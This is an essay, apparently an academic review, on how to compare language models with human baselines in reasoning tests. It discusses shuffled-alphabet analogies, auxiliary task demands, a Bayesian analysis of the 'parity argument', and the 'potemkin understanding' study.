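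Whether a model's tools belong to the model is partly a matter of definition. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind for comparing AI systems with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that people and systems should have the same tools, instructions, examples and response format. They also say that researchers should test a system together with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and users never use the model on its own. They admit that this is awkward, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator.

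### Pages and strings of text

A person solving a three-by-three digit matrix sees a square grid with the numbers in each column lined up. Lewis and Mitchell gave models the same information as a line of text, with marks where the rows ended. A person can look straight down a column, but a model has to work out which numbers belong to it. When GPT-4 fails such a puzzle, the format may be the cause. A picture might not help, because the model would also have to read it correctly.

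*CogGym* (2026) deals with part of this problem by generating both versions of an experiment from one file. A person sees a web page, and a model gets a prompt with the same instructions, materials and response options. Because converting an experiment may change it, the researchers can also give the web version to new participants and check whether the results agree with those of the original study.

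Researchers who don't test people on their own version of a task have to guess whether their human baseline is too high or too low. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on ten interactive psychology tasks, takes nearly all its human scores from published work. For 24 of the 31 detailed baselines, the researchers used the original participants' data, which is better than copying an average from a paper. But their picture-recognition task uses simpler images than the photographs in the original study. People would probably score higher on these images than the old baseline, which would make the agents look better against people than they should. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to test people on all ten tasks themselves.

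### Which people, and were they paying attention?

The right participants depend on the claim. Burnell and colleagues want to know how close a system is to general human ability, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The specialists in *TasteVal* had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the researchers paid them to read up on the topic for 4 to 16 hours before they started. They are a sensible comparison group for a system that might do a specialist's job, but they would be a very strange sample for a claim about "human-level" reasoning. Cowley and colleagues point out that members of the research team are a bad choice for either claim, because they know how the task is supposed to go.

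Even a careful study can test too few people to support its conclusions. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) collected human scores on tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1. Two people did each English task and one person did each task in another language, and all were men aged 20 to 35 who worked with language technology. The large gap in judging how similar two Arabic sentences are, 67.5 for humans and 40.9 for the best model, therefore depends on one man's answers.

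Two people did the English tasks, so the researchers could check whether they agreed. When the two sorted research papers into topics, their groupings matched no better than chance, and people scored 49.2 on that task. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that the task is ambiguous and that a model beating people on it may only have learned the labelling habits of whoever made the dataset, so it would be a mistake to call such a model superhuman.

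Online participants can also click through without reading. Lewis and Mitchell warned theirs that they would lose their payment if they failed the attention checks. Webb and colleagues ended their experiment by asking which item on a list was a vegetable, and everyone got it right. Cowley and colleagues also recommend "gold standard" trials, which are very easy items from the task itself, to catch attentive people who have misunderstood the instructions.

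Excluding people who fail easy items raises the human average, but researchers don't usually exclude models that fail them. When Claude v1.3 and PaLM-2 seemed to miss the instruction to use base 9, their scores stayed in the table. A researcher could report human and model scores with and without the solvers who failed the checks. If the gap changes a lot, some of it comes from misunderstanding the task.

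### The average person or the best one

*TasteVal* compares models with the best human attempt on each task, and at least two people attempt each one. This baseline rises as more people try a task, even if they are no more skilled. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of solving a task. The chance that at least one of two people solves it is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and with five people it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A model that also succeeds 60% of the time would look far worse than people, although it is as good as each of them. If researchers keep the best of several tries by the model, the comparison is biased in the model's favor.

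The average hides how much people differ, and a model can be above average while many people easily beat it. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. They avoid the best score in the sample partly because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Their choice seems right for most claims about human parity, but the best score is more useful when the question is whether a model can do something that no available expert can.

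### When the test demands something extra

Testing people and models under the same conditions doesn't remove a test's auxiliary demands, meaning the skills it requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied these demands in 2024 with pairs of sentences like "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". One method asked a model which sentence was better English and had it answer 1 or 2. The other checked which sentence the model treated as more probable, and it often gave better results. A model may follow the grammar in its own predictions and still do badly when it has to answer a question about grammar.

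This makes it difficult to match the tests. Researchers can't directly read the probability that a person assigns to a sentence, so they have to ask people or observe them in some other way. If a study reads probabilities from the model but asks people questions, only the people face the demands of answering.

Auxiliary demands are one of three kinds of factor that Millière and Rathkopf say can hide a model's competence. Another is a limit on computation, such as a tight token budget. They illustrate it with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model was given a text about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars, and it had to fill in which of the two had been too big. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". The third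 is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers who trained small networks to add numbers on a clock-like scale found that a network could develop a general method and still give wrong answers, because memorized answers interfered until further training removed them.

Millière and Rathkopf's article, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, is open to the objection that a determined defender of a model could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. They count a factor as an auxiliary demand only if it lowers the score and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether the score rises. The second depends on what the ability is, and people can disagree about that in good faith. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside models for the cause of a failure.

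### Do the shuffled alphabets test counting?

Webb and colleagues think GPT-4 does badly on shuffled alphabets because it is bad at counting positions in a list. In Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet (x y l k w b f z t n and so on), the puzzle might be to work out how p d i c changes if b f z t changes to b f z n. If you number the letters by position, b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9 and b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10. The last number went up by one, so p d i c, which is 21 22 23 24, becomes 21 22 23 25. The 25th letter is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver that can't find the positions can't solve the puzzle this way, however well it understands analogies.

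To test their explanation, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run computer code. Without anyone telling it to, it used code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from people's (P = 0.92). Without code, it scored 21.7%. The version that could use code scored 22.5% when told not to, so the rest of the set-up can't explain the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step in words helped a little, but it remained well behind people. In a separate test, it correctly named the interval between two letters of the shuffled alphabet 10.8% of the time, though the intervals ran only from −2 to 2.

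That last figure is oddly low, because picking at random from those few values would be right at least 20% of the time. GPT-4 must often have given answers outside the range or made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Perhaps it sometimes measured the distance in the ordinary alphabet, which would be a failure to use the new order rather than a failure to count. Its wrong answers would show which kind of failure it was.

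A P value of 0.92 also means only that the experiment found no sign of a difference, not that the two solvers are equal. In the 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues checked the code-assisted answers by hand, so they used only 120 puzzles. GPT-4 got 50 of them wrong, an accuracy of 58% with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. If GPT-4 declined to answer a puzzle, they reran it until it gave an answer.

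The errors were also very uneven across kinds of puzzle. With code, GPT-4 did very well on several kinds but missed all 20 puzzles that required replacing an out-of-place letter, although 16 of those answers fit another rule that the example allowed. It also failed nine times out of ten when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two, each time assuming a step of one without using code to check. Webb and colleagues see this as more evidence that counting is the obstacle, but one could also argue that realizing the step needs checking is part of solving the puzzle.

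Lewis and Mitchell, replying to the preprint, deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the given order, and GPT-4 had scored almost perfectly on comprehension checks of both. Even if a puzzle took five such steps and GPT-4 got each right 97% of the time, it would solve 86% of the puzzles, but it solved fewer than half of the simplest ones. The reply is weaker for the older models. When letters had moved, GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time, and GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly 75% of the time.

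Critics also say that counting violates the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed so that arithmetic plays no role. Writing code to turn letters into numbers replaces an unfamiliar order of letters with the familiar order of numbers. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve hard problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 produced the conversion without help.

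I think both sides are partly right, because their tests measure different things. The comprehension check gives the model a letter and asks for the next one. A puzzle also requires the model to see t change to n and recognize that n comes right after t in the new order. Webb's interval test measures this ability, and GPT-4 did terribly on it, although Lewis and Mitchell had tested a different version of GPT-4. So passing the check doesn't show that the model could do everything the puzzle needs. But recognizing that one letter follows another in a new order looks like part of the ability that Lewis and Mitchell meant to test. If so, it isn't an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb here. They say that people also have to keep track of steps, but can easily look back at the printed alphabet. But the alphabet was in the model's prompt too, so the model's problem was using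 it.

The code experiment shows that GPT-4's failures weren't due only to memorizing puzzles about the ordinary alphabet, but it doesn't show that the model matches people without code. It also doesn't isolate counting, since the code supplied both the positions and a familiar number sequence. A cleaner experiment would list each letter's neighbours in the prompt ("after k comes w") without any numbers. If GPT-4 then matched people, finding neighbours in the list was probably the obstacle. It would also be useful to try code on the symbol alphabets, which Webb and colleagues didn't do.

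### What to check in a study

Much of this is easy to check if the researchers report it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why. These are the main things to look for in any comparison between people and models:

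- The people and the model answered the same items, and the human scores don't come from an older study with different materials.
- Both received comparable instructions and practice, and the researchers say how many prompts they tried.
- The study gives the time limit for people and the output limit for the model, ideally with results at more than one setting.
- Tools are the same on both sides, or the claim is explicitly about a model with its tools.
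- Any change of format, such as a grid turned into text, comes with a check that the model can read it.
- The participants suit the claim, and there are enough of them to give a margin of error.
- The study reports how many people failed attention checks and what happened to models that failed comprehension checks.
- The human figure is an average, a percentile or a best score for a stated reason, and the model's figure is calculated in the same way.
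- If the researchers blame a failure on an auxiliary demand, they removed that demand and nothing else, and the score went up.

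## If people fail too, is a model's failure still evidence against reasoning?

Even in a carefully matched study, people may do worse on the altered items. A defender of the model can then reply that people make these mistakes too, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors here: seeing human qualities in a machine too readily, and holding machines to standards that people would not meet either. Written out in steps, the defender's reply is the *parity argument*:

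1. People can reason abstractly.
2. People's accuracy drops on these items.
3. So a drop is compatible with being able to reason abstractly.
4. So a model's drop does not show that it cannot reason abstractly.

### Testing the steps

Nobody in this dispute denies that people can reason abstractly, but a drop in a group's average accuracy doesn't show that its able reasoners got worse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on altered items, everyone may have become a little less reliable, or most people may have done as well as before while a minority who had been relying on habit failed almost every altered item. In the second case, the study contains no example of an able solver who drops. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by giving each person several original items and several altered ones. Lewis and Mitchell's digit-matrix study can't settle the question because each person solved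 puzzles from only one version.

People's accuracy drops on hard symbol puzzles and on syllogisms with believable conclusions, but not on simple puzzles in a shuffled alphabet or when the blank in a digit matrix moves. Where people's accuracy doesn't drop, a defender can't excuse a model's failure by saying that people fail too. Nor can a defender excuse a model's mistakes on easy letter strings by pointing out that people are bad at a different task, such as the Wason card task.

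A drop in performance is compatible with ability, and you can show this without testing anyone. One of Wu and colleagues' tasks asked models for a given note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Musicians often do this by recalling the note in the familiar key and then shifting it to the new one. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time would score 90% in the familiar key and 81% in the new one, because the new one takes an extra step. Wu and colleagues concede this, but add that relying on the familiar key may itself be a sign of overfitting to it, a criticism that would also apply to many good musicians.

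Lewis and Mitchell set a stricter test, writing that a paraphrase of the answer should not affect a person or machine with robust analogy-making abilities. Yet when they rewrote the stories, people's accuracy fell by 8 points. Either people lack robust abilities on those stories, or they can have them and still lose some accuracy.

The final step depends on what "show" means. If it means "prove", the parity argument is right, since a drop in performance can't prove that a solver lacks an ability. But the critics can accept this and still say that a drop is evidence that the model lacks it. Wu and colleagues claimed only that the models' skill rests "at least in part" on habits tied to the usual form of a task. We need probabilities to work out how strong the evidence is.

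### How much the human baseline weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence. The calculation uses the hypothesis's probability before the evidence and how often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

Suppose we start out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that a model has the ability. Suppose also that 5% of able solvers drop on the altered items, and 80% of unable ones. Out of 100 able and 100 unable solvers, 5 able ones and 80 unable ones will drop. So if a model drops, the probability that it is able is 5/85, or 0.06. As a formula:

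P(able, given a drop) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.06

Now suppose that researchers test people and find that able solvers drop 40% of the time. Then 40 able solvers and 80 unable ones will drop, so the probability that a solver who drops is able is 40/120, or 0.33. The drop still counts against the model, but much less.

| Able solvers who drop | Unable solvers who drop | Probability of ability after a drop | Probability of ability after no drop |
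|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A drop in accuracy is uninformative only in the bottom row, where able and unable solvers drop equally often. The last column shows a drawback of the parity argument that its defenders seldom mention. The more often able solvers drop, the less credit a model gets for keeping its accuracy. A model that does so reaches 0.75 in the middle row, compared with 0.83 in the top row.

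Weak evidence can also add up. In the top row, a drop is 16 times as common among unable solvers as among able ones, and in the middle row it is twice as common. Four independent drops of the weaker kind therefore count as much as one of the stronger kind, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But if a model fails four letter-string tests because it has trouble finding its place in a list, the failures aren't independent, and they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

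A human baseline supplies only the 40%, and only under two assumptions. The first is that everyone in the sample was able. If a fifth were not, and dropped 80% of the time, then a 40% rate for the whole group means that able people dropped only 30% of the time, and the model's probability of ability would be 0.27 instead of 0.33. The second is that able models drop as often as able people. They might drop less often, because they don't get bored or tired, or more often, because a test demands something easy for people but hard for models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that extra demands lower scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A drop by a small model is therefore probably weaker evidence of inability than the same drop by a large one.

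The 80% is harder to estimate, because researchers would need solvers they know lack the ability. They could build some, for example by training a small model only on default items.

### Comparing two drops

The table of probabilities treats a drop as either happening or not, but drops vary in size. Two of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments found drops for both humans and models. In the digit matrices they moved the blank, and in the stories they rewrote the right answer so that it no longer copied the original story sentence by sentence.

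| Test | Solver | Usual version | Altered version | Change, in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | People | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 (± 3.4) | 1.34 |
| Digit matrices | GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | −33.3 (± 2.9) | 0.21 |
| Stories | People | 78.3% | 69.9% | −8.5 (± 4.5) | 0.64 |
| Stories | GPT-4 | 86.1% | 72.2% | −13.9 (± 18.5) | 0.42 |

The margins are rough 95% margins, calculated from the number of answers, treating each as independent. They are somewhat too narrow for people, because each person gave several answers.

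The digit matrices are an easy case. GPT-4's score fell by 33 points while people's rose by about 6, a difference of 39 points with a margin of error of about 4.5. No reasonable adjustment to the margin would close that gap. Since people's scores didn't fall on this test, they can't excuse GPT-4's drop.

The story results look like a milder version of the same thing, but they are too imprecise to show much. GPT-4 lost 14 points and people lost 8. The difference is about 5 points with a margin of error of 19, so GPT-4's drop could be far larger than people's, or smaller. The 36 answers behind each GPT-4 figure come from only 18 stories, each asked twice.

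Lewis and Mitchell would have needed about 420 answers per version, from 210 stories instead of 18, to bring GPT-4's margin of error down to the size of the 5-point difference. Recruiting more people wouldn't have helped much. The study already had 720 human answers per version, but all were about the same 18 stories, so the human figure is much less precise for stories in general than for those 18. Lewis and Mitchell cite a larger set of over 1,000 story problems on which people were substantially more accurate than every model tested, but that result doesn't show whether people or models lose more accuracy when the wording changes.

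### Points, odds, floors and ceilings

Measuring a drop by subtracting percentages can mislead when the solvers start from different levels. The alternative is to compare odds. Statisticians usually use the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, because multiplying the odds by a given factor always shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

Suppose an alteration cuts every solver's odds of answering correctly to a third. A solver who is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, which become 33 to 1, or 97%. A solver at 60% falls to 33%, and one at 5% falls to about 2%. The drops are 2, 27 and 3 percentage points, though the alteration made the task harder by the same factor for all three. The small drop at the top is a *ceiling effect*, because a solver with ability to spare can lose some of it without making many more mistakes. The small drop at the bottom is a *floor effect*, because a solver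 who is nearly always wrong has little accuracy left to lose.

Percentage points and odds can rank the same results differently. GPT-4 fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when Wu and colleagues changed how a programming language counts, and from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote logic problems to contradict common sense. In points, the drop on the programs is three times as large, 49 against 16. In odds, the drop on the logic problems is twice as large, a factor of 17 against 8. But odds are unstable near 100%. On a test of 100 items, making two mistakes instead of one halves the odds.

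The score from guessing limits how far accuracy is likely to fall. In the chess task, GPT-4 fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, but guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 lost 34 of its 38 points above chance. Guessing offers no similar help in the program task, where GPT-4 lost more points but kept a larger share of its above-chance accuracy.

Percentage points are the better measure of how many extra mistakes a model will make. Odds are usually better for judging whether an alteration was harder for a model than for people, if they started at different levels of accuracy and neither was guessing or nearly perfect. A conclusion that holds on only one of these measures isn't reliable. GPT-4's performance on the digit matrices fell far more than people's on both measures.

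### Do people fail because they rush?

People recruited online may hurry. If so, their drop in accuracy is a poor guide to what able solvers do when they try, and comparing models with them makes the models look better than they should. Lewis and Mitchell paid $7 for a session of 14 letter-string puzzles that they expected to last 20 to 30 minutes. Webb and colleagues paid $3 for six puzzles that took ten minutes at most. Neither payment depended on correct answers. In the story test, however, Lewis and Mitchell paid $6 plus $1 for each correct answer, and people still did worse on the rewritten stories.

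Economists have tested the "they weren't trying" explanation with far more money, on other problems. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran experiments with 1,236 college students in Nairobi, using problems that included the Wason card task and a Bayes problem like the one worked through above, about the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. (The answer is about 8%, and people usually guess much too high.) Each student first answered questions without a bonus. Then the researchers offered a bonus on a different problem, randomly set at $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a month's income for the typical student.

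The students took the large bonus seriously and spent about 40% longer on the problems, but they clearly improved only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the other five tasks, error rates were statistically indistinguishable from those under the small bonus, and across all six they stayed between 40% and 90%. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers to predict the results, and the researchers expected much larger gains. The most likely explanation is that some problems are so hard that people fail because they lack a good way of looking at them, rather than because they don't try hard enough.

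So haste is a poor explanation of why people fail the Wason task. But Enke and colleagues' explanation is also a problem for the parity argument. If people fail because they lack the skill the item requires, their failure is an example of unable solvers dropping, not able ones, so it doesn't supply the 40% in the Bayes calculation.

The parity argument holds if the question is whether the solver can reason in general. Most people reason well about many things and still turn over the wrong card when testing a conditional rule, so that mistake doesn't show that a person or a model can't reason. If the question is whether the solver can test a conditional rule in abstract form, people's mistakes don't excuse the model's, because both may lack that ability. Much of the disagreement about performance drops comes from switching between these two questions without noticing.

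We can't extend Enke and colleagues' result to altered alphabets or number bases. No published study appears to have tested higher pay for solving altered letter-string problems, and people already do well on the easy ones.

### Would people succeed with enough time?

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would cope if they had ample time, so human mistakes may instead come from a lack of time. A student who gets a sum wrong in her head may get it right with pen and paper.

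Hardly anyone has tested whether people also fail in unfamiliar number bases. A 2025 review, *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, reports relatively little work on how people understand number systems outside base 10. The nearest evidence comes from *The Role of Number Notation* (Krajcsi and Szabó, 2012), in which Hungarian students practiced the symbols of two invented base-4 notations, one that works like ours and one that repeats symbols as Roman numerals do. The students then compared or added numbers. In the addition experiment, the researchers excluded students who got more than 20% wrong, and 19 of the 22 remained, so most could add in an unfamiliar base with good accuracy after some practice.

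That supports Wu and colleagues, with a large reservation. Krajcsi and Szabó made their invented symbols as unlike ordinary digits as possible to avoid interference from ordinary arithmetic, and that interference is most of the difficulty in base 9. Their students had to learn a new system but didn't have to suppress an old one. Practice also didn't help everyone. In the comparison experiment, the researchers excluded 6 of 30 students for using a wrong strategy, usually counting the symbols instead of adding their values.

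*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) offers some evidence that people gain more from practice than models do. Eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all of them finished with a higher total score than the best model, a version of Claude. Some came close to the best possible score. But the sample is tiny, and the game has no unusual rule to learn. For arbitrary card rules, the evidence is against Wu and colleagues' hypothesis. The slowest people in Lampinen and colleagues' Wason experiment stayed near chance on these rules, and the extra 40% of time in Nairobi made no clear difference.

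Even if the hypothesis is right, the same allowance should apply to models. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, objects to the habit of treating human errors as slips in performance while taking a model's errors as proof that it lacks the competence. If people may have paper and unlimited time before we judge them, a model should have room to write out its working and check it. Wu and colleagues partly accept this. They say it is arguable whether their set-up gave the models a sufficient budget, and they treat the 16 worked examples as a way of increasing it. The 11.5-point drop that remained in base 9 is the better figure to compare with people who have time and paper, but nobody has yet collected the human data.

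### Equal drops with different causes

Even if people's performance and a model's drop by exactly the same amount, they may have failed for unrelated reasons. Biologists have long had this problem with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes itself by touching a mark on its own body. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may know the mark is on its own body and not care enough to remove it. It would then behave the same way as an animal with no concept of itself. They also mention the bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

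In the altered puzzles, people may lose track of a rule while they look up symbols, and a model may fall back on the ordinary alphabet. Webb and colleagues argue that GPT-4's errors come from trouble with counting, which would be a third cause. If the causes differ, people's lower accuracy doesn't explain the model's, and it gives only a rough idea of how often a capable model would fail.

Even a more detailed pattern can fit two explanations. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on adding three- and four-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell much more slowly with length in base 10 than in the other bases. They take this as a sign of memorization, because longer sums aren't harder for a solver that has stored the answers. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the training text to contain most of the sums. A well-practised procedure explains the pattern just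 as well, and an adult who has carried at ten since childhood would probably show it too.

### What parity can't prove

The parity argument removes an objection to the claim that a model can reason, but it doesn't support the claim. In the Bayes table, a drop never raises the probability of ability above the initial 0.5, however often able solvers drop.

Matching human accuracy on the Wason task can be weak evidence of reasoning. In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people overall did no better than chance, so a program that picks two cards at random would match their accuracy. It would also match the human drop if people were at chance on both versions. Nobody would credit that program with reasoning. Parity with people should count in a model's favour only when there is also evidence from items that guessing and habit can't solve.

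### Do drops show limited generalization?

Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, hold that performance drops on counterfactual items are compelling evidence against advanced reasoning in language models. They think models extend patterns from their training data, with the prompt selecting which patterns to extend, rather than merely repeating text. For example, a model told once that "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity can interpret new sentences that use the phrase, even though it can't have memorized them. On this view, performance drops under unusual rules because the training data contain fewer relevant patterns.

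Bonial and colleagues borrow a scale from education research that separates remembering, understanding and applying. They argue that language models reach understanding but not application, though they limit this claim to text-only models without tools. A student who understands parts of speech can explain what a verb is and recognize one. A linguist who applies the idea can examine an unknown language and work out which of its words are verbs.

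Much of this still holds if people fail too. A drop in score directly measures how well a skill carries over to a particular change, so a model that falls 60 points in base 9 has generalized badly to base 9. If people's scores also fall, they have generalized badly too. Human scores matter only for claims about what the solver is or which kinds of thinking it is capable of.

Bonial and colleagues do go on to say this, but here their argument is weaker. Their main evidence from counterfactual items is Wu and colleagues' experiment, which tested models from early 2023 and no people. They do cite a human comparison for another task, spotting a faux pas in a short story, where children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82 and the best models 0.4. But those models were versions of Flan-T5, which are even more outdated. The standard that Bonial and colleagues apply to models would also imply that most adults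 understand conditional rules but can't apply them. Most adults pick the right cards when the rule is about drinking age and the wrong ones when it is about letters and numbers, so they too fail to carry a skill from a familiar setting to an unfamiliar one.

They say their account would be incomplete if a model stayed accurate after researchers altered the prompt to rule out help from the training data. People would fail that test on the Wason task, so a model's failure there doesn't show whether it is extending familiar patterns or reasoning the way people do. Failure on short puzzles in a shuffled alphabet is much more informative, because adults and eight-year-olds both solve them.

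## Must a model make the same kinds of mistakes as people?

Two solvers can both score 80% when one has misread a rule and the other has miscounted. Comparing their scores, or drops in their scores, doesn't reveal this difference. The difference matters under the humanlike-mechanism standard, and the best argument for caring about it starts from the fact that a teacher can find out whether a student understands a concept by asking a few questions.

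Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can test a person's understanding with a few questions only because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they could pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

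### Why a short exam works for people

The formal version of the argument has five steps:

1. Take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, and call the set X. For haikus, X includes every poem that someone might offer as one.
2. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that marks each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. F_h is the set of interpretations that people could hold. It contains f* and all the human misreadings.
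4. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that rules out every human misreading. Anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and who agrees with f* on the whole keystone must hold f* itself.
5. F_l is the set of interpretations that language models could hold. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but disagrees somewhere else. Each string that it marks wrongly is a *potemkin*.

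Here is an invented example with three poems. A haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables.

| Solver | Poem A: 5-7-5, about a cat | Poem B: 5-8-5, about a cat | Poem C: 5-7-5, about rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | yes | no | yes |
| Person who thinks the middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three short lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model that rejects all poems about cats | no | no | yes |

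If people make only the two misreadings in the middle rows, Poem B alone is enough to test whether a person reads correctly, because the right answer is no and both misreadings give yes. The model also answers no, so it passes, but it is wrong about Poem A.

The length of the exam depends on how many misreadings are possible. Each misreading is wrong on at least one string, so one question per misreading is always enough. But if a solver could hold any interpretation, the exam would have to include every string in X, because for any string left out, some interpretation would be wrong only on that string.

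Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h, that is, if models and people can misunderstand in exactly the same ways. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. An exam is valid for models if every wrong interpretation a model could hold fails at least one question. Adding Poem A to the exam would catch the model that rejects cats, though no person makes that mistake. The argument therefore shows that whoever writes an exam for models has to know what mistakes models make, not that models must make the same mistakes as people.

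Mancoridis and colleagues also accept that an ordinary benchmark score predicts performance on more questions from the same source, so a model that gets 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. They doubt that the score supports the other conclusions we would normally draw from a student's 95%.

### The test and the rates

Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then asked to fill in the last word of the third line of a poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and it wrote "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it does not. They call this combination of answers "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". That seems too strong, since "soft"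 nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", and a person in a hurry might write it and then admit the mistake.

The full test covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. A correct definition served as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can define a concept clearly has understood it. The models were right 94.2% of the time. Then they had to use each concept in three ways:

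- *Classify*: decide whether an example fits the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and majority votes among three psychologists decided the right answers.
- *Generate*: write a new example under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
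- *Edit*: change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly. On the classification task, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the share so that a rate of 1 matches guessing. The table gives the share before doubling, so every figure is the percentage of wrong answers.

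| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The published rate for classification is therefore 0.55, not 27.5%. The conference proceedings print 0.44, which is probably a misprint, because Mancoridis and colleagues give the same seven model rates there and those average 0.55.

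Mancoridis and colleagues say that potemkins are "ubiquitous" across models, concepts and domains, but error rates varied widely by domain and model. On the generation task, the seven models gave wrong answers an average of 71% of the time for game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for biases. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of biases.

The game theory figure probably reflects the difficulty of the constraints as much as that of the concepts. One prompt asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a stated number of Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A student who understands Pareto optimality could still get this wrong on the first try. Classification errors are highest for the biases, at about 35%. There, the right answer is the psychologists' majority vote about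 a stranger's state of mind, and the psychologists could disagree.

### Can people who state a rule always use it?

For these reasons, we would want human scores on the same tasks, but there are none. Mancoridis and colleagues answered the objection that people might fail too by presenting model errors that they judged a person who understood the concept would not make. Each example is persuasive, but the researchers picked them for that purpose, so we can't use them to estimate how often people would fail.

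A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes the obvious complaint that students pass exams without being able to apply the definitions they memorized. It also objects to the doubled rates, but it then halves all three columns when only the classification column had been doubled, which makes the models look better than they were. The author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, which is sensible but rests on a guess that people's error rate would be below 20–30%.

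Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) provide a little evidence on this point in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, though they designed their experiment for a different purpose. They asked students to solve short pattern puzzles and then describe their strategy. One student gave a correct description, comparing the puzzle to "dog:puppy::cat:kitten", but got only half of the answers right. Another got every answer right, but described the task as fun and the strategy as comparing answers and guessing. Each student answered only four questions, so this is an anecdote, but the first student is a case that the keystone assumption rules out.

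Part of the trouble is that the formal argument doesn't allow for slips. It assumes each solver has one fixed interpretation, so any wrong answer counts as a misunderstanding. By that standard, a person who understands haikus but miscounts a syllable after a long day would also have potemkin understanding. We can't tell from the rates above what share of the models' errors were slips.

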